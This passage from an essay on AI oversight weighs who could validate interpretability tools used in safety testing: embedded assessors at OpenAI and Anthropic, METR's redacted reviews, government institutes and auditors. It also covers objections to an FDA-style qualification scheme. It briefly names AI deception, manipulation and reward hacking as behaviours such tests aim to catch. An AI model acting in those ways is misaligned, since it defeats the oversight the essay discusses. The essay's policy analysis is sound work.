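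Transluce's project is the closest to validating a measuring tool. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The same team could examine how well a dictionary captures them. Goodfire knows the tools best, but it would have a conflict of interest in judging the neuron methods that its own researchers promote.

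Assessors working inside an AI company can also test a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late, since companies use models internally long before release. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will study models during training, evaluation and internal use. An assessor with that access could run a bridging study while the new version is still in training.

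The arrangements have limits. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

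METR's first reports under closer access give some support to both sides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This public disagreement with Anthropic about the threshold is some evidence of independence. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

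Redaction matters more for qualification than for a single risk report, because other companies can't rely on a procedure if they can't see how often it failed. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Researchers could avoid part of the problem by qualifying the procedure on open models, where anyone can repeat the tests. Embedded assessors would then do only the check on each private model.

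Government institutes that test AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could run the common part of the scheme. They have no tool to sell, and they could ask every developer for the same evidence. The FDA's record suggests that they would need dedicated money, specialists and deadlines. In medicine, the regulator that qualifies biomarkers doesn't have to lead their development. Janet Woodcock, who long ran the FDA's drug centre, says outside groups will have to lead that work for the next few years now that the agency has lost staff.

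The remaining candidates are the independent external auditors or evaluators that companies pledged to work with when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They may be the same people as the embedded assessors, since OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting this commitment, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. An auditor without interpretability expertise could still check useful things, such as whether the company wrote its context-of-use statement before it ran the tests and whether it retested the tool after the last update.

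### Objections to a formal scheme

If a central office had to approve every use of an interpretability tool, researchers could reasonably fear the paperwork and the delay. Recent applicants to the FDA typically waited 13 months for an answer to their first letter, and after a wait that long, the model a team was studying would be obsolete. That is a good reason to keep formal decisions for the few uses where a mistake would be serious. The scheme could also be voluntary, as the FDA's is, and ask only for a short declaration when a tool is used just to suggest hypotheses.

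Narrow statements may also stop people from reusing good tools. The FDA advises groups to start with a narrow use and widen it later, but widening has been difficult. Friends of Cancer Research says the FDA gives little guidance on how to request a wider use, and that a group may have to repeat much of the process. A change plan would help with this too. The company with the fraud detector could state from the start that it may add French once the detector passes the same test on 400 French requests.

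Developers may also write the use to fit the evidence, and to some extent they should. A company that finds its detector works only in English should say so, and the FDA can accept a tool for a modified context of use if the data don't support the original one. But the result is misleading if a company tries many uses and reports only the one that passed. If a useless tool has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, and the company tries it on 20 unrelated uses, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To prevent this, the company could file each statement with an assessor before testing, and the assessor could publish the number of statements that failed. If the company narrows a statement after seeing the results, it should test the new version on fresh data.

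A company could still honestly choose a narrow use, pass the test and then rely on the tool for something broader. No rule about how to write the statement prevents that. To catch this, an assessor would have to look at the release decision and ask what the company would have done if the tool had given the opposite result.
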